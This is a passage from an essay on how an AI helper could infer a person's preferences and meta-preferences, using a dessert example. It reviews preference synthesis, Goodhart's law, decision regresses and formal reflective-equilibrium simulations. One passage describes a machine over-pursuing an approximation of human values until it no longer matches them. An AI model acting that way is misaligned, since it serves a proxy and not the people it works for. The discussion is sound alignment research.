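A designer who distrusts meta-preferences could leave them out and repair the inconsistencies directly. He would look for the consistent preferences that are closest to the ones the person already has. *toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences* gives a formula that can do this, which Armstrong's programme uses to combine basic preferences before any meta-preferences come in. In simplified form, it chooses the utility function U that minimizes

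sum over comparisons of (stated difference − difference in U)².

Consistency alone allowed Mara to break her circle of preferences at any point, but the strengths of those preferences may help her choose where. Suppose she prefers cake to pie by 6, pie to ice cream by 1, and ice cream to cake by 2. In any utility function, the differences around a circle must add up to zero, but hers add up to 9. The formula spreads the correction evenly and subtracts 3 from each, which leaves 3, −2 and −1. If pie scores 0, ice cream scores 2 and cake scores 3, so cake is her favourite.

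This is much simpler than a full synthesis because it needs no endorsements, orders or interviews about method. It also gives a definite answer, whereas the axioms alone gave three. It avoids Steiner's objection because it doesn't require Mara to say how to combine her preferences.

But "closest" can mean different things. The formula changes the sizes of her preferences as little as possible, but it reverses two of the three. A designer might prefer to reverse as few as possible and, if he has a choice, to reverse the weakest. He would then reverse only her slight preference for pie over ice cream, and her order would be ice cream, cake, pie.

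Both repairs are minimal and start from the same three comparisons. A designer who uses squared differences assumes that two small changes of mind are better than one reversal that leaves a large mismatch in the strengths. A designer who counts reversals assumes that the direction of a preference matters more than its size. Either designer could ask Mara which assumption she prefers, but that would bring back the meta-preferences he was trying to avoid.

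Repair also treats every inconsistency as a fault in the data, to be removed with as little change as possible. That may be enough for three desserts. It is harder to accept when Mara wants to be both disciplined and spontaneous, because she might reasonably want to keep both wishes despite the conflict. A method that uses only her comparisons can't distinguish the conflicts she wants resolved from those she wants to keep.

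## What if the meta-preferences depend on the model they are meant to choose?

When the helper weighed "Trust what I say when calm" against "Trust what I do", he already had a list of Mara's meta-preferences. He got it by asking her, so he had already assumed that her answers show what her meta-preferences are. Another helper might ignore her answers and get a different list by looking at what she does about her own habits. Each preference model implies its own list of meta-preferences for Mara, which may support that model or count against it.

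### Four versions of Mara

Suppose the helper is choosing only between the choice model and the statement model. On the statement model, he finds Mara's meta-preferences by listening to what she says about how others should interpret her. On the choice model, he has to look for actions that bear on her other actions, such as paying for an app that stops her from ordering dessert in the evening.

One model endorses another if the meta-preferences it attributes to Mara support that other model. A self-endorsing model is one that endorses itself.

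In the first version of the story, Mara never restricts herself, and she tells the helper, "Judge me by my calm words." A helper who starts from the choice model infers that she is content for her orders to count, because she could have restricted herself and hasn't. A helper who starts from the statement model concludes from what she said that she wants to be judged by her calm words. Each helper can claim Mara's support for the model it started with, so neither can use her meta-preferences to persuade the other.

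In the second version, Mara says the same thing but also pays for the app. She has spent her own money to get what she says she wants when calm, so under the choice model she now prefers that her evening choices not decide what she eats. That preference favors the statement model, as her statements already did. Using Mara's meta-preferences works well here because a helper who starts from either model ends up with the statement model.

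In the third version, she keeps the app but tells the helper, "Don't listen to me. Only what I do counts." Under the statement model, she now prefers the choice model. Under the choice model, she still prefers the statement model, because she keeps the app. A helper who follows her words must therefore switch to her actions, and following her actions leads him back to her words. The table adds a fourth version for completeness.

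| What Mara says | What Mara does | The choice model endorses | The statement model endorses | Self-endorsing models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Judge me by my calm words" | Never restricts herself | Itself | Itself | 2 |
| "Judge me by my calm words" | Pays for the app | The statement model | Itself | 1 |
| "Only what I do counts" | Pays for the app | The statement model | The choice model | 0 |
| "Only what I do counts" | Never restricts herself | Itself | The choice model | 1 |

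Someone could dispute these readings, especially the ones that rely on Mara's actions. A strict believer in the choice model might reply that buying the app is just one more choice. It shows that she preferred an evening without dessert at that price, but not which of her choices should count. Not buying it is even weaker evidence, since she may never have heard of the app. So a helper has to assume which actions express Mara's meta-preferences before he can infer them from what she does.

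### How many self-endorsing models are there?

If the helper adds the two-selves model to his list, there may be anything from zero to three self-endorsing models. It might seem that a longer list would make it easier to find exactly one. As an illustration, suppose there are n models and each endorses one of the n at random. Each then has a 1/n chance of endorsing itself, so on average there is one self-endorsing model, however long the list is. The chance that there are none is

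(1 − 1/n)^n,

which is 25% for two models, about 30% for three, and close to 37% for a long list. The chance of exactly one falls from 50% for two models to about 44% for three, and also approaches 37%. A longer list therefore makes a unique answer slightly less likely.

Real endorsements aren't random. Someone who bothers to tell others how to interpret her probably thinks her statements matter, so the statement model may endorse itself more often than it would by chance.

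A more serious problem is that a model can easily endorse itself. Suppose a third helper believes that Mara wants whatever her horoscope recommends, and that she wants other people to interpret her by her horoscope. His model endorses itself, and nobody can refute it by watching her, because he can always suppose that she is very bad at following horoscopes.

We could do the same for any model by adding that Mara wants others to use it. So the number of self-endorsing models is unlimited until the designer decides which models to take seriously. He can't use Mara's meta-preferences to make that first decision, because he needs a model to find out what they are.

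### Modelling people as they want to be modelled

Charlie Steiner distrusted Armstrong's reliance on meta-preferences but still gives them an important role in his own work. In *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of posts about machines that learn human values, he accepts that choosing a model is circular and tries to do without a true answer.

The title refers to Goodhart's law. When people pursue a measure of what they want, the measure tends to stop matching what they want. Steiner's example is a trainer who rewards dolphins for each piece of rubbish they bring her, and so teaches them to tear the rubbish into smaller pieces. The trainer knows that she wanted a clean pool. Designers of AI systems worry that a machine might similarly learn a good approximation of what people value, pursue it very hard, and end up in a situation where the approximation is no longer accurate.

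Steiner objects that this way of putting it compares what the machine has learned with a person's true values, which he doesn't believe exist. A person is a physical system, and someone who knew the exact state of Mara's brain could still draw different conclusions about what she wants. On his view, we can only compare one set of inferred values with others. He thinks choosing between them should involve learning how people want to be modelled, instead of deriving a model from principles that ignore people's wishes.

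This changes what a helper should worry about. He can't miss Mara's true values, but he can model her in a way that goes against her meta-preferences, settle a disagreement between models in a way she dislikes, or put her in a situation so strange that it no longer makes sense to attribute preferences to her. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last post of the series, Steiner notes that the first of these worries is self-referential, and adds, "I think that's acceptable."

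He doesn't give one clear argument for this, but the series suggests a few. He thinks people may want an AI system to reason about them in a particular way without having any deep justification for it. He also points out that everyone has to start with some assumptions. Setting out to learn Mara's values already involves choosing them over, say, the goals of evolution, and that choice is much like a meta-preference. Finally, he hopes only to end up "somewhere in the fuzzy blob of values that can be imputed to us", and several models of Mara might achieve that equally well.

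### Is the circle acceptable?

It seems fair to use Mara's meta-preferences to reject a model, even though they come from that same model. In the second version of the story, a helper who keeps using the choice model is acting against his own account of what Mara wants. We can object to that without knowing her true values. Some philosophers defend circular justification in general, but Steiner doesn't need to defend so broad a claim.

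The first version is harder for him, because both models pass. Steiner can say that both are acceptable accounts of the same person, and that the helper needn't treat them as rival guesses about a hidden fact. But the helper still has to choose a meal. When models conflict, Steiner mainly advises being cautious and staying in situations where the reasonable ones roughly agree. Suppose ten models of a person's tastes rate a strange new meal. Nine give it 2 out of 10, and the last gives it 1,000. A helper who takes the average gets 101.8 and serves the meal, while a helper who gives more weight to the low ratings serves something else.

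That is good advice about strange meals, but Mara's models disagree about ordinary cake on an ordinary day, so a helper can't avoid the disagreement by keeping her life normal. Each option scores 1 on one model and 0 on the other, so comparing their lowest scores gives him no reason to prefer either.

In the third version, no model passes. One reader of Steiner's posts thought that cases like this were no worse than any other inconsistency, since any method for helping people must also deal with someone who wants the orange whenever she is holding the apple, and the apple whenever she is holding the orange. That's true, but we know what she prefers in each position, so we could weigh the two preferences against each other as Armstrong does. The two models of Mara disagree about which meta-preferences she has, so the helper has nothing to weigh until he has chosen a model or found some way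 of using both.

Steiner acknowledges that where a system like this ends up depends on where it starts. He also lists as unsolved the problem of how to extract higher-order preferences from a model of a person and turn them into changes in how the system learns. He is right that the circularity doesn't make the approach useless, because a test that some models fail is better than no test. But it's quite possible that every model will fail, or that several will pass and make different recommendations.

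### Sharing the weight

Perhaps the trouble comes from requiring each model to endorse exactly one model. Mara might want her words to have most of the influence and her actions some. The arithmetic below illustrates how partial endorsement could work, but no one has proposed it as a theory about real people.

Take two methods for finding out what Mara wants. The first relies on her words, and the second on her actions. According to the first method, she wants her words to have 0.8 of the influence and her actions 0.2. According to the second, she wants her words to have 0.3 and her actions 0.7. The helper starts by giving the first method some weight w and the second 1 − w. He then lets each method pass on its weight in those proportions, so that the first method's new weight is

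new w = 0.8w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.3 + 0.5w.

He repeats this for as long as he likes. The table shows how much weight two helpers give Mara's words, one who starts by trusting only her words and one who starts by trusting only her actions.

| Round | Starts with words only | Starts with actions only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.700 | 0.450 |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.525 |
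| 4 | 0.625 | 0.563 |

Each round halves the distance to 0.6, so the weights approach 0.6 and 0.4 from any starting point. After seven rounds, two helpers who began with opposite views differ by less than 0.01. They reached agreement by using Mara's meta-preferences, even though they interpreted them differently.

If each method backs only itself, however, the weights never change, so the starting weights decide the result, as in the first version of Mara's story. If each method backs only the other, as in the third version, the weights swap every round unless they are equal. A helper who starts with 0.9 and 0.1 moves to 0.1 and 0.9, then back again, and never settles.

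To see how common these bad cases are, let a be the share that the first method passes to itself, and b the share that the second method passes to the first. Then

new w = b + (a − b)w.

Each round multiplies the distance between two helpers' weights by a − b. The distance shrinks unless a − b is 1 or −1, which happens only when each method gives all the weight to itself or each gives it all to the other. So the helpers converge if even one method gives some weight to both. This is encouraging, because most people probably think both words and actions count for something.

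The final weight on Mara's words is b / (1 − a + b), which is 0.6 with the figures above. If the first method kept 0.95 of its weight each round instead of 0.8, its final weight would rise to about 0.86. A method that keeps all its weight ends up with all the weight there is, even if the other method passes it only one part in a hundred each round. It's hard to see why Mara's stubbornness about her words should give them so much authority.

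Somebody also has to decide that the methods should share weight like this, and that the shares should be the same in every round. Mara may have a view about that too, for instance that a friend shouldn't choose her dinner by repeated multiplication. To respect this view, the helper needs a method for choosing between ways of combining methods, and then perhaps another method for choosing that method.

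### Deciding how to decide

Armstrong stops this regress by putting his own default method at the top, but it might stop by itself. In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, the economist Lipman (1991) studies people for whom thinking takes time and effort, and proves that a similar regress does, in one sense, stop by itself. He begins with a remark by Savage, whose theory of rational choice requires a person who bets on a remote digit of π to compute that digit first, even if the prize isn't worth the effort.

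Suppose a woman can take either $100 or a payment that depends on a 500-digit number. The payment is nothing if the number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The number is printed in front of her, so she has all the information she needs, but she can't tell by looking whether it is prime. She could try to work it out, but first she would have to decide whether that was worth the trouble, which program to use, and perhaps whether to buy a book about algorithms. An economist who assumes that she chooses the best way of deciding is still assuming perfect rationality, but about how she decides instead of which option she takes.

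Lipman builds up her options in stages. He starts with the actions she could take. Since she is unsure which is best, he adds every way she could investigate them. She is unsure about those too, so he adds ways of investigating the investigations, and so on. Lipman proves that there is a set of options so complete that this process adds nothing to it. Mathematicians call such a set a fixed point. An economist who uses this set can assume that the woman takes whichever option looks best to her, because every way of improving her choice is already among the options.

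Reaching the fixed point can take more than an ordinary endless sequence of levels. For example, a procedure might start with an investigation from the first level, continue with one that first appears on the second, then one from the third, and so on forever. No finite level contains this procedure, so it is missing even after we have collected everything on all of them. We then need further levels, called transfinite, that come after all the finite ones. Lipman shows that the process reaches a fixed point at some transfinite level. The ordinary sequence is enough if each procedure has a limit on its number of steps, and each calculation has finitely many possible results and uses no more than a fixed, finite number of the person's doubts.

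The proof also requires that there be some limit, possibly infinite, on how much a single calculation can reveal, and that adding new options not change how the person sees the old ones. Lipman defends the second condition by pointing out that the economist adds the options on paper, where they can't affect the person. But when a helper asks Mara about her meta-preferences, his questions put new options in front of her, and the Bonn experiment suggests that the way he describes them could matter a lot.

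The result gives no method for constructing the fixed point. Lipman also takes the person's perceptions as given and leaves open how to work them out from the facts, which he expects to be difficult. Working them out is the main problem for Mara's helper. Even at the fixed point she will still have some doubts, since no procedure can remove doubts about itself.

It would also be a mistake to use Lipman's last step to decide between the models of Mara. He assumes that people do what they perceive to be best, and asks what else could explain why someone would see one action as best and choose another. On the statement model, Mara often does this, and a defender of that model could explain it by saying that someone showed her a dessert menu. Lipman's assumption is reasonable for his purpose, which is to show that economists can consistently model people with limited rationality. But a helper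 who applied it to Mara would be assuming something very close to the choice model.

### When the levels converge

Philosophers have met a similar regress in ethics. A person who is unsure which moral theory is correct could act on the most probable one, or weigh what each theory recommends. If she is unsure which of these to do, she seems to need a third principle, and so on. Andrew Sepielli hoped that each step up would rule out at least one of her options, so that a finite list would shrink to one. Another philosopher has since proved that the levels converge under certain conditions, though not always in the way Sepielli hoped.

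Suppose Mara's helper thinks it equally likely that a dessert tonight is worth 1 to her or worth 0. He isn't sure how to deal with this uncertainty and thinks two rules are equally likely to be right. The first takes the average, giving 0.5. The second is more cautious and takes the midpoint between the average and the lowest value, giving 0.25. He doesn't know which value to use, so he applies both rules to 0.5 and 0.25 and gets 0.375 and about 0.313. The next round gives about 0.344 and 0.328. With more rounds, both values approach one third.

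To guarantee convergence, he must consider only finitely many rules, and each must give an answer in every case. Small changes in a rule's input values must lead to only small changes in its output. He must also use the same rules, with the same credit, at every level. Most importantly, he must always compromise, so that an option's final value lies strictly between the highest and lowest values still under consideration, unless those are already equal. If he is willing to continue through transfinite levels, he can drop the conditions about small changes and using the same rules.

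Sepielli's hope also fails in this example. Suppose the alternative to dessert is a walk worth exactly one third. At every finite level, the averaging rule values the dessert slightly above the walk and the cautious rule values it slightly below, so neither option is ever eliminated. The two are in fact equally good, but the helper could discover this only by proving it, not by working through the levels one at a time.

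The condition about compromise is the hardest to meet. Suppose the helper is 99% sure that the dessert is worth 1 and thinks there is a 1% chance it is worth nothing. At every level, he gives 99% of his credit to averaging and 1% to a rule that considers only the worst case. The averaging rule values the dessert at 0.99, then about 0.98, then about 0.97. By the 917th level the value is below 0.0001, so a rule he thought was almost certainly wrong has determined the outcome. If he also gives a little credit to a rule that considers only the best case, the range of values never shrinks.

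The proof's author concedes that such stubborn rules are hard to dismiss entirely, and people certainly have stubborn meta-preferences. "My calm judgement always wins" is an ordinary resolution, and it behaves much like the method that kept all its weight. A person who makes it wouldn't accept that a long enough series of compromises had proved her wrong.

The proof also assumes a correct rule at each level and a single scale on which to compare the values. Those assumptions suit a person who wants to know which moral theory is true, but they suit Mara's helper only if there is a correct way to interpret her, which he would have to assume from the start.

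### A rule that doesn't need her approval

Tarsney argues in *Metanormative Regress* that the regress shows we must accept at least one rule from outside, meaning one that applies to a person whatever she thinks of it. If every rule applied to her only when she was sufficiently confident of it, then doubts at every level would leave her unable ever to make a rationally guided decision, which seems unacceptable. Each rule she might use would depend on another that she also doubted.

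A moral rule could have outside authority, meaning that it applies to a person whatever she believes. Then if eating factory-farmed meat is in fact permissible, and slightly better for her than any other diet, she ought to eat it, even if good arguments have convinced her that it is seriously wrong. Tarsney thinks we can avoid this conclusion by giving outside authority instead to the enkratic principle, which is much weaker. Roughly, it requires a person to act in line with her own beliefs about what she ought to do. It applies to her even if she doubts every moral theory and the principle itself.

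In the afternoon, Mara thinks she ought to give up dessert. If she still thinks so when she orders cake, her order is irrational under the principle, which is close to what the statement model implies. If by nine o'clock she has come to think that she has good reason to enjoy herself, the principle supports ordering the cake. The principle doesn't determine which of these beliefs she should trust. Tarsney is also concerned with what a person rationally ought to do, so a helper would need a further assumption to infer what Mara prefers.

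Still, if Mara has doubts or conflicts at every level and the helper wants to defer to her anyway, he must use at least one rule that doesn't depend on her approval. One such rule is "Do what her meta-preferences recommend," which is respectful even though she didn't choose it.

Designers of AI systems face a further difficulty because they have to put their rules into practice. Robinson (2025), in *The AI-design regress*, argues that designers face a regress like the philosophers', and that existing ways of dealing with it stop at points that are either too arbitrary or too difficult to implement. Both criticisms seem fair when applied to the methods a helper might borrow. Armstrong admits that parts of his default are arbitrary, and Lipman's fixed point would be very difficult to implement because he proves that it exists without showing how to find it.

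### Learning at every level

A designer could also build a system that keeps learning at every level. Demski (2020) proposes a research programme with this aim in *Learning Normativity*. He uses "normativity" to mean correct behaviour, roughly in the sense of the word "should". He thinks norms come out of complicated negotiations between people, so we needn't assume that they maximize any set of values.

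His later post *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* starts from the problem that designers have no perfect measure of success to give a machine. The usual response is to let the machine be uncertain about what people value and learn more over time. But the designer then has to specify how it learns, and that specification may be wrong too. So Demski wants the machine to learn what people value, how to learn what they value, how to learn that, and so on, with every level open to correction. He also assumes that feedback is imperfect at every level, so the machine has to learn how to interpret it.

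Nobody can give feedback on infinitely many levels, so such a system has to use feedback on one level to learn about others. Suppose Mara tells it one evening, "You should have let me have the cake." The next afternoon she adds, "Ignore what I say when there's a menu in front of me." Her second remark is feedback on the first, but the system could also use it to reinterpret things she said at other dinners. If she later regretted that advice, the system could become more careful about all her advice on which remarks to ignore. A few dozen remarks might teach it something about every level.

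This idea is attractive for a helper stuck in the third version of Mara's story. He doesn't have to decide today whether her words or her actions are the final authority, because there isn't one. If she turns out to have been joking when she said "only what I do counts", a system like Demski's could learn this and disregard the remark, but a helper who had built the remark into his method could not.

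But the designer still has to make several choices. He has to decide how a remark on one level bears on the next before the system can use what it learns on one level at another. The system can revise that decision later, but only by using what he gave it at the start. He also has to choose its initial beliefs and whose feedback it receives. Most importantly, he has to decide what counts as feedback. If he counts Mara's remarks but not her orders, the system starts out close to the statement model, and everything it learns about how to interpret her will come from what she says. It would probably take many desserts for the system to learn that she had been telling it what her mother wanted to hear.

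## Does reflective equilibrium lead to a single answer?

Every method so far has needed a starting assumption that Mara didn't choose. Many philosophers wouldn't mind, because they think everyone has to start somewhere and can correct a bad start later. Mara could test an assumption against her judgements about particular dinners. If it led to a conclusion she couldn't accept, she could change the assumption, and if she found it more convincing than her judgement about a dinner, she could change the judgement instead. Once nothing needed changing, her assumptions and judgements would be in reflective equilibrium.

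### Adjusting rules and cases

*Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (Beisbart and Brun, 2024) traces the method to Nelson Goodman, who proposed it in the 1950s to explain how people justify rules of inference. In his account, people amend a rule if it allows an inference they are unwilling to accept, and they reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. Goodman admitted that this is circular but thought the agreement between rules and inferences was all the justification either needed.

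John Rawls named reflective equilibrium and brought it into ethics with *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He began with considered judgements, such as the judgement that slavery is unjust. He left out judgements that people make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. A person then looks for principles that explain the remaining judgements. She will rarely find any that fit them all, so she revises both principles and judgements until they agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes Rawls as saying that people have considered judgements "at all levels of generality".

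In 1979, Norman Daniels distinguished a narrow version of reflective equilibrium from a wide one. In the narrow version, a person adjusts only her judgements and principles. In the wide version, she also considers background theories, for example about human psychology or what makes someone the same person over time. These theories can give her a reason to prefer one set of principles to another even if both fit her judgements equally well.

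The method stops when judgements, principles and any background theories fit together, and resumes if a new case or argument upsets that fit. It has no rule for which to revise when they conflict. Freivogel (2023) points out in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* that Rawls asked whether everyone would reach the same equilibrium but declined to speculate.

### Bob's two sentences

In *Tendencies in reflective equilibrium*, Scott Alexander imagines asking Bob for a fair punishment for a homeless man who steals $1,000. Bob says ten years. After Bob has forgotten the question, someone asks him about a hedge fund manager who steals $1,000,000, and he says five years. Alexander thinks that if Bob saw both answers, he would probably admit to prejudice and choose new sentences that punish the larger theft more.

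But he could do this in many ways. He could keep ten years for the homeless man and give the manager twenty, or keep five for the manager and give the homeless man two. Even a stricter principle allows more than one answer. If Bob decides that sentences should be proportional to the amount stolen, he could keep his answer about the homeless man and give the manager 10,000 years, or keep his answer about the manager and give the homeless man less than two days.

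Bob could also keep both answers and find a principle to fit them. Alexander mentions a formula that multiplies the amount stolen by ten and divides it by the thief's net worth. This gives exactly Bob's sentences if the homeless man owns $1,000 and the manager owns $2 million. Alexander doubts that Bob would endorse an equation that described how he really decides. One reader of the essay offered Bob a better defence, that people picture the homeless man pointing a gun at a cashier and the manager sitting at a spreadsheet. Violence is a good reason for a longer sentence, but Bob was told nothing about a gun.

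Alexander advises keeping whatever one endorses more strongly. Bob can often use this to decide what to give up, since he probably cares more about treating rich and poor alike than about any particular number, but it won't give him the new numbers. Alexander thinks that a tendency that survives this process "in your current state" is about as close to a preference as a person can get. That qualification matters for Mara because her state changes between afternoon and evening.

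### Mara's judgements and principles

Suppose Mara makes five judgements about what she wants:

- She wants coffee after dinner, which she says when calm and also orders.
- The cake she ate on Tuesday was a lapse.
- The cake she ate at her sister's wedding was not a lapse, although she had sworn off dessert that afternoon.
- She wants to see Japan, which she often says when calm but has never had a chance to act on.
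- She wants the window seat, which she always takes and never mentions.

She then considers two principles. The first, "My calm words show what I want", fits her judgements about coffee, Tuesday and Japan, but it implies that the wedding cake was a lapse and has no implication for the window seat. The second, "My actions show what I want", fits her judgements about coffee, the wedding and the window seat, but it implies that Tuesday's cake was not a lapse and has no implication for Japan.

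If Mara starts with what she says when calm, she could make an exception for celebrations. She would then have to decide whether a colleague's birthday or the end of a difficult week counts as one. Or she could allow no exceptions and conclude that the wedding cake was a lapse after all. If she starts with her actions, she could decide that she was too hard on herself about Tuesday. Each of these revisions removes a conflict, and a reasonable person might make any of them.

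The outcome also depends on which judgements Mara is allowed to start with. At nine in the evening, she may judge that eating cake tonight is not a lapse. Rawls would probably exclude this judgement because she is tempted and stands to gain. His filter seems sensible for questions of justice, where someone with a stake in the answer is a poor judge. But here the question is which of Mara's states of mind has authority over the others, and admitting only calm judgements favours the statement model before she has adjusted anything. *Reflective equilibrium is enough* argues that the method is more plausible without Rawls's filter. A designer who agrees must include the evening judgements, which means Mara will start with many more conflicts.

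### A model of the process

Critics have long complained that the method is too vague to test. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) respond with a version a computer can run. It starts from a fixed list of sentences and their negations, with the logical relations between them. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts. Her theory is a set of sentences she uses as principles, plus whatever follows from them. The theory must be consistent, but her commitments may contain hidden contradictions, as most people's do.

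Beisbart and colleagues score each combination of commitments and theory on three measures. Account measures how closely the consequences of the theory match the commitments. Systematicity is higher when the theory has few principles compared with its consequences. Faithfulness measures how much the person has kept of her starting commitments, and she loses nothing by adding new ones. The total is

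score = α_A × account + α_S × systematicity + α_F × faithfulness,

where the three weights add up to 1. In their main examples, the weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

Each measure has the form 1 − x². For faithfulness, x is the number of starting commitments that the person has dropped or denied, divided by the number of sentences on the list, not counting negations. For systematicity, x is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of consequences. For account, x is the sum of the mismatches between theory and commitments, divided by the number of sentences. A commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply counts as 1, and a consequence that the person hasn't accepted counts as 0.3. Because x is squared, one small mismatch lowers the score very little, but each further mismatch lowers it more.

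The person begins with her commitments and finds the theory that gives the highest score. She then holds that theory fixed and finds the commitments that give the highest score. She repeats the two steps until neither changes anything.

Beisbart and colleagues use seven abstract symbols as the sentences in their examples. Mara's two principles and five judgements have the same logical relations, so we can use her sentences instead. She starts by accepting all five judgements. In the run they describe, her first theory has two principles, "My actions show what I want" and "I want to see Japan". She adjusts her commitments to match, giving up her judgement that Tuesday's cake was a lapse. In the next round, she finds that a theory with only the first principle scores higher, so she drops "I want to see Japan" from her theory. She then drops it from her commitments too, because her theory no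 longer implies it. Two more steps change nothing, and she stops.

She now thinks that her actions show what she wants and that neither cake was a lapse. She has no view about Japan.

But the computer chose its first theory at random from two that were equally good. The other was "My calm words show what I want" together with "I want the window seat". If the computer had chosen that one, Mara would have concluded that both cakes were lapses and been left with no view about the window seat. Both results have the highest score that any combination can get. In both, the theory implies all her commitments and nothing else, which Beisbart and colleagues call a full equilibrium. Mara can therefore end up with either the choice model or the statement model from the same judgements and weights.

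This tie depends on how evenly the two principles fit Mara's starting judgements. In another of the examples, the person starts by denying one of the sentences that Mara accepts here. For Mara, this would mean that she already thought the wedding cake was a lapse. There would then be one best result, in which she trusts her calm words, so changing that one judgement is enough to decide between the models.

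### How much simplicity?

Mara loses her wish to see Japan because the weights strongly favour a simple theory. This seems odd, since the wish conflicts with nothing. The table applies the formula to four of the positions she could end up in. Account is 1 in each because her commitments match her theory exactly.

| What Mara ends up accepting | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Score with weights 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | Score with weights 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 |
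|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her calm words show what she wants | 1 | 0.918 | 0.992 | 0.964 |
| The same, and she wants the window seat | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| All five judgements, and neither general principle | 0.673 | 1 | 0.820 | 0.967 |
| Only that she wants coffee | 1 | 0.673 | 0.967 | 0.856 |

The weights in the last column, which Freivogel also tested, are higher for faithfulness and lower for systematicity. With them, Mara does better to keep the window seat as a separate principle than to drop it. Keeping all five judgements and rejecting both principles does better than the other three positions only if faithfulness counts for more than fifteen times as much as systematicity.

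With the original weights, an account of Mara that includes only her liking for coffee scores higher than one that keeps all her judgements, because any theory with a single principle gets the maximum score for systematicity, however little follows from it. Freivogel and Cacean (2024) recognize this as a shortcoming in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* and discuss other measures. Results this empty make up only about 0.9% of the highest-scoring combinations in the original version of the model, according to *Trivial Endpoints*, an appendix to their report.

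### What the simulations found

Beisbart and colleagues prove that the process always stops. The list of sentences is finite, so there are only finitely many positions, and the person can never return to one she has left because every change raises the score. The process may still stop below the highest possible score, because she changes only her theory or only her commitments at each step, and may need to change both at once to do better. In 500 runs with random starting commitments, 95% ended with the highest possible score, and three quarters of those were full equilibria. In another 500 runs with random weights, the figures were 88% and 65%.

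Freivogel used the same model to study whether people end up agreeing. He generated 13,000 sets of logical relations between seven sentences and gave each set two random starting points, for a total of 26,000 cases. He chose weights that often lead to full equilibria (0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness), but only 13,621 of the cases reached one. Of these, 10,440 (77%) could reach only one full equilibrium, and the rest could reach several, depending on how the computer broke ties.

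He then looked at the 2,444 pairs in which each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium. In 648 of them (27%), both starting points led to the same one. That is a fair amount of agreement for starting points chosen at random, but nearly three quarters of the pairs reached different equilibria.

Freivogel also used a looser test, which counts two positions as compatible if a person could accept both without contradiction. Of the pairs he compared, 7% were compatible at the start and 31% at the end. Some of this increase has little to do with agreement between people, because a starting position that contradicts itself can't be compatible with any other, and the process removes such contradictions.

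One common objection to reflective equilibrium is that it can justify anything. To test this, Freivogel took 30 sets of logical relations and ran the process from all 2,186 possible starting points in each. In a typical set, 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, but there were only 22 different equilibria among them, so the process rules out most positions. Yet in every set, each sentence appeared in at least one equilibrium and its negation in another, so a person could end up accepting or rejecting any given sentence, depending on where they started.

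The results depend on the weights, as the next table shows. The first two percentages cover only cases that reached a full equilibrium.

| Weights for account, systematicity and faithfulness | One start leads to a single equilibrium | Two starts lead to the same equilibrium | Compatible pairs, before and after | Typical number of different equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 83% | 34% | 18% and 57% | 16 |
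| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 77% | 27% | 7% and 31% | 22 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 78% | 31% | 5% and 31% | 32 |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 79% | 24% | 13% and 30% | 33 |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 78% | 15% | 13% and 23% | 55 |

Agreement is greatest when systematicity has the most weight and least when it has the least. Freivogel suggests this is because few theories are both simple and rich in consequences, so people who insist on simplicity have fewer theories they can settle on. He thinks critics of the method have underestimated this effect. He may be right, but then a designer who wants everyone to agree could produce most of that agreement by insisting on simplicity, whether or not the people concerned care about it.

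These figures come from random logic puzzles, so they do not estimate how often real people agree. Still, they suggest what might happen in Mara's case. The two starting points in a pair could belong to one person at different times, and Mara starts from different judgements at three in the afternoon than at nine in the evening. She might reach a different equilibrium from each.

### Adjusting one thing at a time

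In the original model, the person has to consider every possible theory or every possible set of commitments at each step. Freivogel and Cacean also tested versions in which she changes her view about one sentence at a time, which is closer to what Goodman described and to what Mara could realistically do.

In these versions, the person is more likely to get stuck below the highest possible score. With the original scoring, 76% of the end points had that score when she considered everything, compared with 33% when she made one change at a time. The report's chapter *Global Optima and Fixed Points* adds that even considering everything found only 49% of the best combinations, while making one change at a time found 27%.

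Several combinations are also often tied for best. In *General Ensemble Properties*, another chapter, 62% of the cases with the original scoring had more than one best combination, and the average was about five, with a lot of variation. Freivogel and Cacean draw no general conclusion about how well the method performs, because too much depends on the weights and other details of the set-up.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, used a different model and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They guaranteed that each person would reach an equilibrium and put many constraints on how people deliberate, but still found it surprisingly difficult to get a community to converge on a small number of equilibria. Since two such different models both leave people with several equilibria, the result is less likely to be a quirk of one scoring formula.

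Real people may not reach an equilibrium. A forum comment, *A couple of quick points about “reflective equilibrium”*, suggests that someone's conclusions might keep changing as she goes back over arguments she has already considered. The proof that the process stops doesn't exclude this, since it assumes that the list of sentences, the starting commitments and the weights all stay the same. If Mara cares more about simplicity in the afternoon than in the evening, a change that raises her score in the afternoon might lower it in the evening, and she could cycle through the same positions indefinitely.

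### Choosing the weights

Choosing the weights means taking a view on how to work out what Mara wants. A high weight for faithfulness means that she should keep the judgements she already has, and a high weight for systematicity means that her preferences should follow from a few principles. If Mara has opinions about either, they are meta-preferences, and they may be as inconsistent as the ones she hoped the method would reconcile. For example, she wants to live by her considered judgement, which might favour a simple rule about dessert, but she also wants to be spontaneous, which might favour having no rule.

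Beisbart and colleagues describe three ways to set the weights but don't choose among them. Philosophers could agree on weights characteristic of the method, perhaps by finding those that make its results most plausible. The weights could instead depend on the topic and context, or each person could set her own.

If philosophers set the weights by looking for plausible results, they will favour whichever account of Mara's wishes seems right to them. If the weights depend on context, a designer has to decide what a restaurant context requires. Letting Mara choose the weights shows the most respect for her, but Beisbart and colleagues warn that the method would then give little specific advice and might seem arbitrary. If she prefers one result, she could pick the weights that produce it.

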